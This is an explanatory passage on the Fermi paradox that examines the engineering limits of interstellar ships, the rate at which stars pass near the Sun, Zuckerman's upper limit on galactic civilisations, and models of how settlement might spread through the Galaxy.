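A starship could use interstellar gas to slow down. A magnetic sail is a large loop of current-carrying wire whose magnetic field deflects charged particles in the gas. *Spacecraft With Interstellar Medium Momentum Exchange Reactions* (2018) describes how the resulting drag could bring a fast ship to rest relative to the gas. The gas usually moves at tens of kilometres a second relative to the target star, and a small engine could remove this remaining speed. *Wind–Pellet Shear Sailing* (2022) outlines a mission that would put 500 kilograms into orbit at Alpha Centauri,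 the nearest star system, after 27 years. The plan is preliminary and relies on a series of propulsion systems, most of which nobody has built.

### Dust, and ten thousand years of wear

A one-milligram grain of dust striking a ship at 0.01c releases as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, and at 0.1c as much as 100 kilograms. Most interstellar grains are far smaller. If space contains one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre and a hundredth as much mass in dust, each square metre of the ship's front would sweep up about 1.6 grams of gas and 16 milligrams of dust over 100 light-years. That gas density is higher than in most of the Sun's surroundings.

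At 0.01c, that much dust has enough energy to vaporise about half a millimetre of graphite. Impacts throw out more material than they vaporise, so the shield would have to be thicker, perhaps by centimetres, but this is a small burden for a 1,000-tonne ship. At 0.1c, the damage per light-year is about a hundred times worse. The main danger at 0.01c is hitting a rare large grain, and nobody has good figures for how many lie along a given route.

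Wear is a harder problem, because a ship would have to last 10,000 years. The longest-lived interstellar craft, the Voyagers, have worked for 49 years. They run on heat from decaying plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 88 years, so practically none would be left after 10,000 years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a ship could carry a uranium reactor and switch it on near the end of the trip.

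Spare parts solve only part of the problem. If a component lasts 100 years on average, the ship will use about 100 of them on the trip, and 150 would almost certainly be enough. But this assumes that the spares don't deteriorate in storage and that some machine, which also wears out, can fit them. A ship that could make its own parts from raw material would avoid both problems, and so would a ship with a crew. Long describes "world ships", which would carry whole communities between stars at 0.015 to 0.03c and take 3,300 to 6,700 years to travel 100 light-years. Nothing in physics forbids such a ship, but no machine humans have built comes close to lasting that long, and engineers have less evidence about endurance than about any of the other obstacles.

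### What a ship would cost

In an appendix entitled "Interstellar Travel Is Inexpensive", Zuckerman estimated in 2002 that the trip would take the work of a million people for a hundred years and cost roughly 10 trillion dollars. He compared this with a decade of the world's arms race. Even after inflation, the cost is less than a fifth of what the world economy now produces in a year.

The figure comes from Singer's chapter in the book Zuckerman edited with Hart, and is for a ship driven by Singer's pellet stream. Zuckerman's conversion into dollars works out at $100,000 per person per year. Since nobody has built even a small part of the accelerator, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Energy alone would not push it that high at 0.01c. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the kinetic energy of a 1,000-tonne ship would cost about $125 billion at that speed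 and $12.5 trillion at 0.1c.

Prices may fall a long way before anyone launches. Scientific American puts the present cost of laser power at about 100 dollars a watt, at which Starshot's laser array would cost 10 trillion dollars. The project was counting on one to five cents a watt. Crawford thinks that anything heavier than a tiny laser-driven probe may have to wait for a civilisation that already uses the energy and materials of its whole planetary system. Ten trillion dollars would be a much smaller share of such a civilisation's income than of ours.

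### Whether to wait for a faster ship

A civilisation that can build a ship that travels at 0.01c might do better not to launch it. If it could build one that travels at 0.02c within 5,000 years, the later ship would reach a planet 100 light-years away first. Centauri Dreams, writing about Bailer-Jones's textbook *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, also notes that new missions can make old ones obsolete before the old ones arrive.

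Waiting for faster ships eventually stops being worthwhile, however. Suppose the best available speed doubles every 500 years. Waiting leads to an earlier arrival as long as another year's progress takes more than a year off the journey, which stops being true when the journey takes about 1.44 times the doubling time, or 720 years. If progress slows down first, it is worth leaving sooner. Either way, the wait lasts thousands of years, while the Sun stays within 100 light-years of a passing star for a million years or more. Waiting might therefore explain why a civilisation has not set out, but only if that civilisation is young.

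Not everyone plans to wait for faster spacecraft. A nonprofit group plans to launch a small probe called Fermi Explorer by 2029. The probe, which the group has not built yet, would use existing electric thrusters on a flight of about 80,000 years past Alpha Centauri. In *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029*, Wall (2026) quotes the group's president, Philip Johnston, as hoping to be "the first to leave and the last to arrive".

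### The speed the argument needs

In 2002 Zuckerman wrote that practical voyages should take a few hundred years, and perhaps 1,000 at most. A ship must travel at 0.1c to cover 100 light-years in 1,000 years, and at 0.01c it can reach only the stars within 10 light-years. His 2026 paper accepts a trip of 10,000 years, which lets a ship cover 100 light-years at 0.01c. The lower speed reduces a fusion rocket's mass ratio from 400 to 1.8. This makes the second premise much easier to defend in its later form, provided that someone is willing to start a project whose results are 10,000 years away.

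He concedes that if starships cannot reach even 0.01c, the distance of 100 light-years may have to shrink. That would greatly affect his conclusion, because the number of stars that pass within a given distance of the Sun grows with the square of that distance. The table uses his limit of 10,000 years for a trip and leaves the rest of his argument unchanged.

| Top speed | Reach in 10,000 years | Upper limit on civilisations in the Galaxy |
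| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01c | 100 light-years | 10,000 |
| 0.003c | 30 light-years | 110,000 |
| 0.001c | 10 light-years | 1,000,000 |

A slower ship could make the trip with a far less exotic engine. At 0.001c, or 300 kilometres a second, it would take 100,000 years to travel the full 100 light-years, which is only a ten-thousandth of the billion-year lifespan that Zuckerman imagines. In 2006 the European Space Agency and the Australian National University tested an ion thruster with an exhaust speed of about 210 kilometres a second. With that exhaust speed, a ship could reach 0.001c and stop again with a mass ratio of 17. It would also need a light reactor that ran for a very long time, which nobody has built.

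Starships have a minimum useful speed, because nearby stars typically drift past one another at about 50 kilometres a second, and a ship no faster than that could miss the Sun altogether unless its home star happened to pass very close. The visit argument therefore requires a minimum speed of several hundred kilometres a second if the civilisation will wait 100,000 years, 0.01c if it will wait 10,000, and 0.1c if it will wait only 1,000. Known physics allows all three speeds, but human engineers have not achieved any of them in a craft that could stop at another star, and no spacecraft has yet worked for even 100 years.

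## How many stars have passed close to Earth

A ship that takes 10,000 years to cover 100 light-years can bring visitors only from stars that come within that distance. About 730 old, single, Sun-like stars are within 100 light-years of the Sun today, according to Zuckerman's figures. Because stars drift, far more have been that close at some time since Earth became recognisable as a living world.

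The stars near the Sun orbit the centre of the Galaxy in roughly the same direction, but each also has its own motion. Fernandez-Puig, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar encounters in the solar neighbourhood*, calculate that Proxima Centauri, the Sun's nearest neighbour, will be closest to the Sun in about 27,000 years, at 3.2 light-years. A small orange star called GJ 710, now 62 light-years away, will pass 0.2 light-years from the Sun in 1.3 million years.

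Zuckerman takes 48 kilometres a second as the typical speed of one star relative to another. At that speed a star covers 160 light-years in a million years. Its path through a sphere with a radius of 100 light-years averages 133 light-years, so it stays in range for about 830,000 years. Zuckerman writes that a passage takes a few million years, which is too long for 48 kilometres a second and fits better with the 10 kilometres a second he used in 2002. The difference hardly weakens his argument, since 830,000 years is still more than 80 times as long as the trip.

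### The volume a moving disc sweeps out

To count the passing stars, imagine that they all stand still while the Sun moves through them, carrying a flat disc of radius R that faces the way it is going. Every star that the disc hits is one that passes within R of the Sun. In a time T, at speed V, the disc sweeps out a cylinder of length VT and cross-section πR². If each cubic light-year contains n suitable stars, then

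number of passing stars = n × V × πR² × T.

Stars arrive from every direction, but the formula still works because a sphere has the same cross-section from every side. The number of stars that pass within a distance R grows with the square of R, whereas the number within R at any one moment grows with the cube. Half of the stars that come within 100 light-years also come within 71, and one in a hundred comes within 10.

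Zuckerman uses n = 3.6 × 10^-4 stars per cubic light-year, V = 48 km/s, R = 100 light-years and T = 2 billion years. The speed is 1.6 × 10^-4 light-years per year, so

length: 1.6 × 10^-4 × 2 × 10^9 = 320,000 light-years

cross-section: π × 100² = 31,400 square light-years

volume: 320,000 × 31,400 = 1.0 × 10^10 cubic light-years

stars: 3.6 × 10^-4 × 1.0 × 10^10 = 3.6 million.

Zuckerman's answer is "about 2 million". The mismatch probably comes from the density. *The Initial Mass Function Based on the Full-sky 20-pc Census* (Kirkpatrick, Marocco and colleagues, 2023), which he cites, lists about 3,600 individual objects within 20 parsecs (65 light-years) of the Sun. It reports four stars for every brown dwarf (an object too light to burn hydrogen), so about 2,900 of the objects are stars. Zuckerman assumes that 30 per cent of stars have a suitable mass and that half of those are old enough.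 That leaves about 430 stars in 1.2 million cubic light-years, or 3.7 × 10^-4 per cubic light-year, which is almost exactly his n. But those 430 include stars in binary and multiple systems, while his 2 million is supposed to include only single stars.

His other figure is 200,000 old, single, Sun-like stars within 200 parsecs. That gives a density of 1.7 × 10^-4 per cubic light-year and a count of 1.7 million. So "about 2 million" is reasonable for single stars, and 3.6 million is about right if stars with companions are included.

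The figure of 200,000 is an estimate. The census covers only a thousandth of the volume, so Zuckerman must have scaled up its count. The age of a star outside a cluster is also hard to measure, and he thinks astronomers would have to examine about 300,000 stars to be sure of including all the old ones.

Most of these stars would be unsuitable for a civilisation. Results from NASA's Kepler telescope suggest that about 30 per cent of them have a rocky planet at the right distance for liquid water. Zuckerman guesses that a tenth of those planets have life and assumes, purely for illustration, that a tenth of the planets with life have both land and ocean. That leaves 600 such planets within 200 parsecs. The same fractions applied to the 2 million passing stars give 600,000 planets that might be habitable, 60,000 with life, and 6,000 that also have both land and ocean, where he thinks technology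 could develop.

### Checking the count against real stars

Hansen and Zuckerman (2021), in *Minimal conditions for survival of technological civilizations*, calculated that 15.4 stars pass within a parsec of the Sun every million years. They used a density of 0.1 stars of any type per cubic parsec and a speed of 48 km/s. That speed combines the spread of nearby stars' velocities in three directions, which is 37 km/s towards and away from the Galactic centre, 24 km/s along the direction of rotation and 18 km/s up and down, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

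Fernandez-Puig and colleagues counted close passages between stars, using 3,765 star systems within 25 parsecs of the Sun. For each system, they extended its neighbours' paths in straight lines 470,000 years into the past and the future. This gave 15,733 passages within a parsec. After correcting for fast stars that start too far away to be in the sample, they estimated 10.6 ± 4.5 passages per star per million years. The Sun is typical, with six passages over the same 940,000 years before correction.

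Earlier studies found rates of 11.7 and 19.7. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues suspect that bad distance measurements inflated the higher one. Benford (2021), in *Is ET Lurking in Our Cosmic Backyard?*, uses the higher rate to estimate how many probes could have come from passing stars. He calculates that a star of any type comes within 10 light-years every 5,000 years, which would mean 40 million within 100 light-years over 2 billion years. On Zuckerman's figures, about 7 per cent of nearby stars are old, single and Sun-like. Benford's rate therefore yields 2.8 million such stars and the rate of 10.6 yields 1.4 million, compared with Zuckerman's 2 million.

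*Concepts for future missions to search for technosignatures* (2021) gives a much higher rate, one star within a light-year every 100,000 years. This looks like a confusion of units, because that rate is about right for a parsec. For a light-year, it should be roughly one star every million years.

The speed of 48 km/s may be a little low. It measures how fast a star moves relative to the average of its neighbours, and two stars each moving at that speed will typically approach one another faster, by a factor of up to about 1.4. Fernandez-Puig and colleagues found a median of 61 km/s in the passages they counted, which would raise Zuckerman's total by a quarter. Old stars may be faster still, since *Deciphering the evolution of the Milky Way discs* (2021) reports that the spread of velocities in the Galaxy's thin disc, where the Sun orbits, increases with the age of the stars.

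A bigger uncertainty is whether today's rate has held for the past 2 billion years. The Sun may have formed further from the Galactic centre than it is now, or nearer to it, where stars are more crowded. Martínez-Barbosa, Jílková and colleagues (2016), in *The rate of stellar encounters along a migrating orbit of the Sun*, traced three possible orbits back through a model of the Galaxy. If the Sun has stayed at about its present distance, 39 stars per million years have come within 6.3 light-years. That is equivalent to 10.4 within a parsec, which agrees well with the modern count. If the Sun migrated, the figure within 6.3 light-years is 21 or 63, depending on the orbit. The Sun's history could therefore cut Zuckerman's total of 2 million by almost half or raise it by about 60 per cent, but that total is still much more certain than most numbers in this subject.

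### From passing stars to a limit on civilisations

Zuckerman writes N for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy at any one time that are interested in contact. To get from passing stars to N, he starts with 200 billion stars in the Galaxy and supposes that half of them are old. Thirty per cent of the old ones have a suitable mass, which makes 30 billion, and about 20 billion of those are single. The share that has passed near the Sun is

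2 million ÷ 20 billion = 10^-4, or one in 10,000.

If N civilisations are scattered at random among the 20 billion stars, about N × 10^-4 should have come within range. For 10,000 civilisations that number is one, which gives his upper limit.

Zuckerman makes a similar estimate from the 200,000 stars now within 200 parsecs. They are a hundred-thousandth of the total, so if astronomers could show that none of them is beaming signals at Earth, the limit on N would be about 100,000. Passing stars give a limit ten times lower, despite the shorter range, because their number adds up over 2 billion years.

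Zuckerman stops at this order of magnitude. A firmer limit depends on how likely it is that nobody would have come by chance. Suppose that each civilisation in range has an independent probability p of sending something that we would have noticed, whatever its reasons for going or staying at home. The expected number of arrivals is then p × N × 10^-4. For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of none at all as

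e^(−p × N × 10^-4).

With N = 10,000 and p = 1, this is e^-1, or 37 per cent. A Galaxy with exactly as many civilisations as Zuckerman's limit allows, all of them certain to send a ship, would still have left Earth alone more than one time in three. To bring the probability down to 5 per cent, the expected number of arrivals has to be 3, so the limit at 95 per cent confidence is

N < 30,000 ÷ p.

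The limit on N is 300,000 if one civilisation in ten would send something noticeable, and 30 million if one in a thousand would. The absence of visitors limits only the product of N and p, so we can't tell from it whether the Galaxy has a few civilisations that would send something or a great many that mostly wouldn't.

The limit also depends on how far ships travel and how long Earth has been recognisable. In the table, p is 1, and the shorter period is for observers who could detect oxygen only in visible light.

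| Range, light-years | Stars passing in 2 billion years | 95% limit on N | Stars passing in 500 million years | 95% limit on N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20,000 | 3 million | 5,000 | 12 million |
| 30 | 180,000 | 330,000 | 45,000 | 1.3 million |
| 100 | 2 million | 30,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 |
| 300 | 18 million | 3,300 | 4.5 million | 13,000 |

If every civilisation were willing to wait 30,000 years for a ship travelling at 0.01c, the range would be 300 light-years and the limit would fall to 3,300. The number of stars in the Galaxy matters less. For a range of 100 light-years, the limit would be 15,000 if the Galaxy had 100 billion stars instead of 200 billion, and 60,000 if it had 400 billion.

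By Zuckerman's guesses, the Galaxy has about 60 million old, single, Sun-like stars with a planet that has life, land and ocean. The limit of 30,000 civilisations would mean that fewer than one in 2,000 of those planets has a civilisation that sends ships at any given time.

### Civilisations that come and go

So far the calculation includes only civilisations that already exist when their star comes into range. Others would begin while their star is in range, and if civilisations are short-lived, these make up most of the total. Zuckerman does not calculate their number, but he gives the figures needed to do so.

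Let L be the average lifespan of a civilisation. To keep N of them in existence, the Galaxy has to produce N/L new ones a year. About 730 of its 20 billion suitable stars are within 100 light-years of the Sun at any moment, so over 2 billion years the number of civilisations that begin in range is

(N ÷ L) × (730 ÷ 20 billion) × 2 billion years = N × 73 years ÷ L.

Adding the civilisations that drift into range gives

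expected arrivals ≈ p × N × (10^-4 + 73 years ÷ L).

The two terms in the bracket are equal for a lifespan of 730,000 years, which is close to the time a star spends in range. For a lifespan of 100 million years, the second term is less than 1 per cent of the first, and the limit stays at 30,000/p. For a lifespan of 10,000 years, the second term is 73 times the first, and the limit drops to about 400/p.

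The limit is stricter for short-lived civilisations because N counts only those alive at the same time. If each lasts 10,000 years, a new one has to appear somewhere in the Galaxy every 25 years to keep 400 in existence. That adds up to 80 million over 2 billion years, about three of which would have begun within 100 light-years of Earth.

But a ship would take 10,000 years to reach Earth from 100 light-years away, so a civilisation that lasts 10,000 years would have to launch it on its first day to see it arrive. The limit of 400/p therefore assumes that such short-lived civilisations send probes whose results they will never see. If they send a ship only when the journey takes less than a tenth of their lifespan, their range shrinks to 10 light-years and the limit rises to about 360,000/p.

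Crawford considers a very optimistic Galaxy in which a new civilisation appears every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist today, the nearest probably several thousand light-years away, and 10 billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history. By the formula above, 73 of those would have begun within 100 light-years of Earth in the past 2 billion years. But a ship travelling at 0.01c would cover only 10 light-years in a civilisation's lifetime, and the expected number within that distance is 0.07. Non-arrival is therefore strong evidence against this scenario if probes commonly outlive their makers, but almost no evidence otherwise.

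Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, work in the other direction, using the absence of contact to limit L, the average lifespan of a technological civilisation. They assume a million Earth-like planets, each of which produces one such civilisation during the 5 billion years that it can support life. The number existing at once is then L divided by 5,000 years. Because we have met nobody, they require this number to be at most one, which limits L to 5,000 years.

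That requirement is far stricter than the evidence of passing stars supports. In Rahvar and Rouhani's model of the Galaxy, with L at 5,000 years, the expected number of civilisations within 100 light-years of Earth over the whole 2 billion years is about 0.015, so we would expect no visitors. The average lifespan would have to be about 150 million years for the expected number to reach 3, even if every civilisation in range sent a ship. Rahvar and Rouhani partly concede the point, accepting that civilisations lasting between 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist at the same time without ever finding each other.

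### The stars left out

Zuckerman excludes stars below 0.44 times the Sun's mass, which are most of the red dwarfs. He thinks their planets are poor places for life to last, and cites James Webb Space Telescope observations suggesting that two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 have lost their atmospheres. He also excludes binaries, although Hansen and Zuckerman put the share of Sun-like stars in systems of two or more at 44 per cent.

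These exclusions hardly affect the limit on N, because it depends only on the ratio of passing stars to the Galaxy's total, and including another type of star adds to both counts. With binaries included, 3.6 million of 30 billion stars have passed close to Earth, or 1.2 in 10,000. With every type of star included, about 25 million of 200 billion have passed, which is also 1.2 in 10,000. A particular type would change the result only if it were much rarer or much more common near the Sun than elsewhere.

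Red dwarfs could have inhabitants even if life never begins there. Hansen and Zuckerman suggest that a civilisation whose star grows too hot could wait for another star to pass nearby and move to it. Since most stars are red dwarfs, it would probably end up orbiting one. They estimate that 30 per cent of surviving civilisations would orbit smaller stars than the ones they began with, or 72 per cent if civilisations take as long to develop as ours did. Hansen (2021), in *Unbound Close Stellar Encounters in the Solar Neighborhood*, has since listed 132 candidate passages within 100 parsecs of the Sun that might suit such a move. A civilisation that moves this way still occupies only one star, so the meaning of N doesn't change.

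A civilisation may instead keep its old home as it adds new ones. If each civilisation occupies k stars and every settlement is as likely to send a ship as the original, the limit on the number of civilisations falls to 30,000/(k × p). With 1,000 settled stars each, the limit is 30/p. Settlements founded close together might all pass the Sun or all miss it, but the stars' own motions would scatter them over a few million years.

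The hardest assumption to test is that the Sun's part of the Galaxy is typical. Most of the stars that have passed the Sun in the past 2 billion years orbit at roughly the Sun's distance from the Galactic centre. Few come from the crowded inner disc, where Hansen and Zuckerman put the density of stars at up to 4.4 times the local value. Rahvar and Rouhani leave out the central bulge because close encounters there would disrupt planets' orbits. Other astronomers have suggested that civilisations would be most likely to last in globular clusters, which are dense balls of very old stars. If civilisations are ten times as common per star in regions whose stars never pass the Sun, the limit for the whole Galaxy rises almost tenfold, to nearly 300,000/p. If they can arise only in a ring at about the Sun's distance from the centre, which holds a tenth of the Galaxy's stars, the limit falls to 3,000/p.

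## How fast a spreading civilisation would fill the Galaxy

The count of passing stars limits only civilisations whose ships make a single trip. The expansion argument also applies to civilisations on the far side of the Galaxy, and it depends on how long their colonies would take to spread to the Sun.

Hart assumed that ships would travel at 0.1c. His first 100 destinations are all within 20 light-years, so none of the first trips would last more than 200 years. If each colony launched its own ships immediately, the settlement front would also advance at 0.1c, crossing 65,000 of the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 650,000 years and the full width in a million. If each colony first paused for about as long as a voyage lasts, these times would roughly double.

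Hart used these figures to reject the idea that other civilisations exist but have not had time to get here. He divided the Galaxy's ten billion years into 5,000 periods of two million years. The idea requires the first civilisation able and willing to travel between stars to have appeared less than two million years before us, after thousands of periods without one, which he considered too great a coincidence.

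His assumptions about the ships are optimistic. He expected them to need about nine times their own weight in fuel to reach 0.1c and stop, which implies an exhaust speed of about 26,000 kilometres a second, more than twice what the Daedalus designers expected. But the argument also works with much slower ships. If they travelled at 0.01c, and settlers paused between voyages for as long as each voyage took, the front would cross the Galaxy in 20 million years, or 0.2 per cent of the Galaxy's age.

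### Probes that copy themselves

Moving living settlers between stars takes a lot of energy. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate by Stephen Ashworth for a ship that carries 10,000 people at 0.05c. The ship would weigh ten million tonnes and need 6.9 × 10^24 joules, as much energy as humanity would use in 11,500 years at its current rate. Ashworth calculated that a civilisation of 900 billion people, spread through a whole planetary system, would generate that much in about six years.

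Tipler replaced the settlers with self-replicating probes. Replying to Tipler in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), the biologist Leonard Ornstein observed that machines avoid both the cost of keeping human-like colonists alive and the colonists' fragility. In Tipler's description, quoted in Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out von Neumann probes*, a probe arrives at a star, uses the raw materials there to make copies of itself, and launches them at the nearest stars, where they do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann had already shown that a machine able to build anything, including itself, is possible in theory.

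A civilisation that sends out self-copying probes pays only for the first one. If every probe makes two copies, each generation is twice as large as the last, and the 38th has more probes than the Galaxy has stars. Sending a separate ship from home to each of 200 billion stars, at Zuckerman's estimate of 10 trillion dollars a ship, would cost more than the world economy could produce in ten billion years.

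Tipler thought the initial investment would be smaller than the cost of running a 10-megawatt radio beacon for several hundred years, according to a passage reproduced by Quotewise. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 300 years would cost about $2.6 billion. That comparison leaves out most of the difficulty, which is inventing the machine. Nobody has yet built one that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock, though Tipler cited experts who expected one within a century. The engineer Alex Ellery published a paper in 2022 titled *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. A conference abstract, *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, describes work on 3D-printing whole robots from materials found in space.

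Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues credit both Hart and Tipler with a crossing time of 650,000 years, but Tipler's own figure was 300 million years. He assumed present-day rockets, and crossing 100,000 light-years in that time requires an average speed of 100 kilometres a second. His longer crossing time is still only 3 per cent of the Galaxy's age.

### Whether slow population growth would hold the front back

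Eric Jones of Los Alamos simulated the expansion with a model in which a colony sends out ships only after its population has grown large. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues report that the edge of the settled region in his model advanced at 6 per cent of the ships' speed, so a civilisation with ships travelling at 0.1c would fill the Galaxy in about 17 million years. According to *Estimates of expansion time scales*, which presents similar simulations, the expansion slows or halts only under extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or the range of the ships.

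William Newman and Carl Sagan argued in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), the report version of a paper they published in 1981, that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed at which settlement spreads. They pointed out that the Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled Iberian ports, the Iberians reached America, and the United States then explored the solar system. Each colony took centuries or millennia to gather the resources for its own expeditions.

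A 1,000-year wait before each colony launches its own ships would not make expansion too slow to have reached Earth. If the ships cross 10 light-years in a century, the front still crosses the Galaxy in 11 million years. Newman and Sagan get a far slower front because they assume that populations hardly grow and very few people leave.

They treat settlers as spreading like a gas, with ships leaving mainly from worlds at the edge of the settled region. The speed of the front is then roughly

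√(growth rate × emigration rate × spacing² ÷ 6),

where the spacing is the distance between neighbouring worlds fit for settlement. They take a growth rate of 0.01 per cent a year, at which a colony of 10,000 people needs about 140,000 years to reach ten billion. Their emigration rate is one person in 100 million a year, equivalent to a planet sending off a millionth of its people every century. With worlds about 10 light-years apart, the front advances at roughly a millionth of a parsec a year, or just over one kilometre a second. That is slower than the Voyager spacecraft, and the front would need about 26 billion years to cross the Galaxy.

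Newman and Sagan defend the low growth rate with a calculation by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. If humanity kept growing at 2 per cent a year and spread at the speed of light, then in 500 years every habitable planet within 160 light-years would be as crowded as Earth. Even the fastest possible expansion can't keep up with exponential growth, so any long-lived civilisation must limit its numbers.

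That shows why population growth must eventually slow, but it doesn't determine the emigration rate. Newman and Sagan put the rate for the European colonisation of North America in the eighteenth century at 3 people in 10,000 a year. With that rate in their formula and everything else unchanged, the front moves about 170 times as fast and crosses the Galaxy in 150 million years. They think sending people by starship at that rate would be far too expensive. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues object to the idea that crowding drives settlement, because starships could do little to relieve it and most human migrations probably had other causes. The objection is even stronger for self-replicating probes, whose numbers depend on how fast they can copy themselves.

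Newman and Sagan's best-known conclusion is that a civilisation about 200 light-years away would have to settle more than 200,000 planetary systems and last more than 30 million years before its front reached Earth. (At the front speed they give, it would take over 50 million years, and Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues quote a minimum of only 3 million from the 1981 version.) With no population growth, the minimum lifetime is 13 billion years. Newman and Sagan inferred that Earth is unsettled because there are too many other worlds to settle first.

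Zuckerman replied that the civilisation would know from its telescopes which of those 200,000 systems were worth visiting. His guesses about how common life is imply only about 170 living worlds within 200 light-years, and a ship travelling at 0.01c could fly directly to any of them within 20,000 years. Newman and Sagan had allowed for missions to targets of special biological interest. But they overlooked the oxygen in Earth's air when they thought that a neighbouring civilisation would have had no reason to pick Earth before the planet began leaking radio and television signals.

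Zuckerman's reply doesn't speed up the front, though, so it gives no reason to expect settlers from distant parts of the Galaxy.

### Colonies that lose interest

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, proposed a different obstacle, based on percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous solid. Ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a few stars, and some colonies never send ships. Suppose each colony can reach five new stars. If one colony in ten goes on to send ships, each active colony produces only half an active successor on average, and the expansion dies out. If half do, each active colony produces 2.5 on average, and the expansion continues. Near the threshold between these two outcomes, the expansion can go on indefinitely but leave large empty pockets surrounded by colonies that have stopped, and Earth might be in one of these pockets.

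Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman tested Landis's explanation in a three-dimensional simulation, and their results did not support it. They found no empty region more than about 30 light-years across, according to Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012).

Both models treat the stars as fixed, but a star moving at 30 kilometres a second relative to its neighbours travels 30 light-years in 300,000 years. A ring of uninterested colonies would therefore break up, and active ones would drift into the gap. Landis's model also assumes that a colony that loses interest never regains it, however its culture changes.

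Empty pockets can persist for a while. Schleicher and Bovino (2022), in *The Fermi paradox*, repeat Osame Kinouchi's argument that a nation could contact everyone on Earth within a century if it tried, yet about 200 groups in Amazonia have had no contact with the outside world, by the Brazilian government's estimate. Any of these groups might wrongly conclude that it was alone. But settlers would have had to miss Earth for hundreds of millions of years, far longer than the centuries these groups have gone without contact.

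### A settlement front among moving stars

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues built a model that includes the motion of the stars. Its ships have a fixed speed and a maximum range, and a settled system must wait a set interval between launches. Only a fraction f of systems is suitable for settlement. The team calls this the Aurora effect, after a Kim Stanley Robinson novel in which a planet turns out to be habitable but impossible to settle.

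Whether the settlers can spread from star to star without waiting depends on

η = f × ρ × d³,

where ρ is the number of systems per cubic light-year, about 0.0023 near the Sun, and d is the range of the ships. The average number of settleable systems within range is about 4.2 times η. The researchers scattered points at random in a box and counted how many systems a civilisation could reach by hopping between them. Once η reaches about 0.88, which means an average of 3.7 settleable systems in range, nearly all of them join into one network. One civilisation could then settle them all, even if the stars stood still.

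If η is much lower, most settlements have nowhere to send a ship until a suitable star drifts into range. The average wait is 1 ÷ (π × f × ρ × d² × v), where v is the typical speed of the stars. The table uses a range of 10 light-years and a speed of 30 kilometres a second.

| Settleable fraction f | Settleable systems in range | Average wait for one to drift into range | Range needed for η = 0.88 |
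| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.6 | 14,000 years | 7 light-years |
| 0.1 | 1 | 140,000 years | 16 light-years |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 460,000 years | 23 light-years |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.4 million years | 34 light-years |

Where settleable systems are plentiful, the settlement front moves almost as fast as the ships. A ship travelling at 0.01c takes 1,000 years to cover 10 light-years. If each new settlement then needs a century to launch the next ship, the front crosses the Galaxy in about 11 million years.

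Where suitable systems are scarce, the stars' own motion carries the settlements outwards. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres a second and would cover 100,000 light-years in 300 million years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues treat this as the maximum time needed to cross the Galaxy, whatever the range or speed of the ships and however few systems are suitable. This figure is rough because stars orbit the Galaxy's centre and don't fly straight across it. The researchers expect a fuller treatment of those orbits to shorten the time, because the orbits would mix settled stars with unsettled ones.

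Filling the space behind the front takes little longer. One settlement becomes 100 billion after about 36 doublings, so the Galaxy would be too young to be full only if each settlement took more than 270 million years to found another. Even if every system were suitable, a delay that long would require ships with a range of less than 0.07 light-years, a sixtieth of the distance to the nearest star. If settlements last, the model therefore supports Hart, because slow ships and scarce worlds can delay the front only by less than the Galaxy's age.

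### Settlements that die out

The outcome changes if settlements have limited lifetimes. In the model, a settlement dies when it permanently stops launching ships because its inhabitants become extinct, run out of resources or give up settling. Other settlements can then resettle its system.

Let X be the fraction of settleable systems with a living settlement. T_s is the average lifetime of a settlement, and T_l is the average time it needs to launch a ship to another suitable system, including any wait for one to drift into range. Settlements appear at a rate of X(1 − X)/T_l, because a ship founds a new one only if its target is empty, and disappear at a rate of X/T_s. When the two rates balance,

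X = 1 − T_l/T_s.

If settlements last ten times as long as they take to launch a ship, 90 per cent of the suitable systems are occupied. If they last only twice as long as a launch takes, half are occupied. If they last less time than a launch takes, the average settlement dies out before it can found another, and the share of occupied systems falls to zero.

In this model, the Galaxy can be inhabited and still have empty systems, a possibility Hart did not consider. But for it to be inhabited and mostly empty, with X above zero and below 10 per cent, the average lifetime has to be between 1 and 1.11 times T_l, and nothing in the model makes the two times so close.

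Schleicher and Bovino found a similar switch in a separate model, in which civilisations last a million years and also arise independently on planets with animal life. When each civilisation founded an average of one colony every ten million years, settlement hardly changed the total number of civilisations, which was about ten million. When the average interval between colonies equalled a civilisation's lifetime, the total rose about tenfold. When the interval was a third of the lifetime, nearly every habitable planet had a colony. A 30-fold increase in the settlement rate therefore took the Galaxy from negligible settlement to nearly full, a small range given that nobody can estimate the rate to within a factor of 1,000.

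Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues then asked how long one suitable system, such as ours, might go without a settlement. If settlers arrive at random, the probability that none come in a time T is

e^(−X × T/T_l).

In one of their examples, 3 per cent of systems are suitable, settlements last a million years, and ships have a range of 10 light-years. T_l is then about 350,000 years and X about 0.65, so the formula gives a probability of 0.15 that nobody comes in a million years. The researchers describe this probability as roughly 0.1.

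In one of their simulations of 10,000 systems, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average but needed 210,000 to launch a ship, so by the formula X should have been zero. Settlement continued anyway where several suitable systems happened to be close together, because a neighbour could soon replace a settlement that died. Large empty regions separated these clusters, and in one run with a few such clusters, a system had about an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without settlers.

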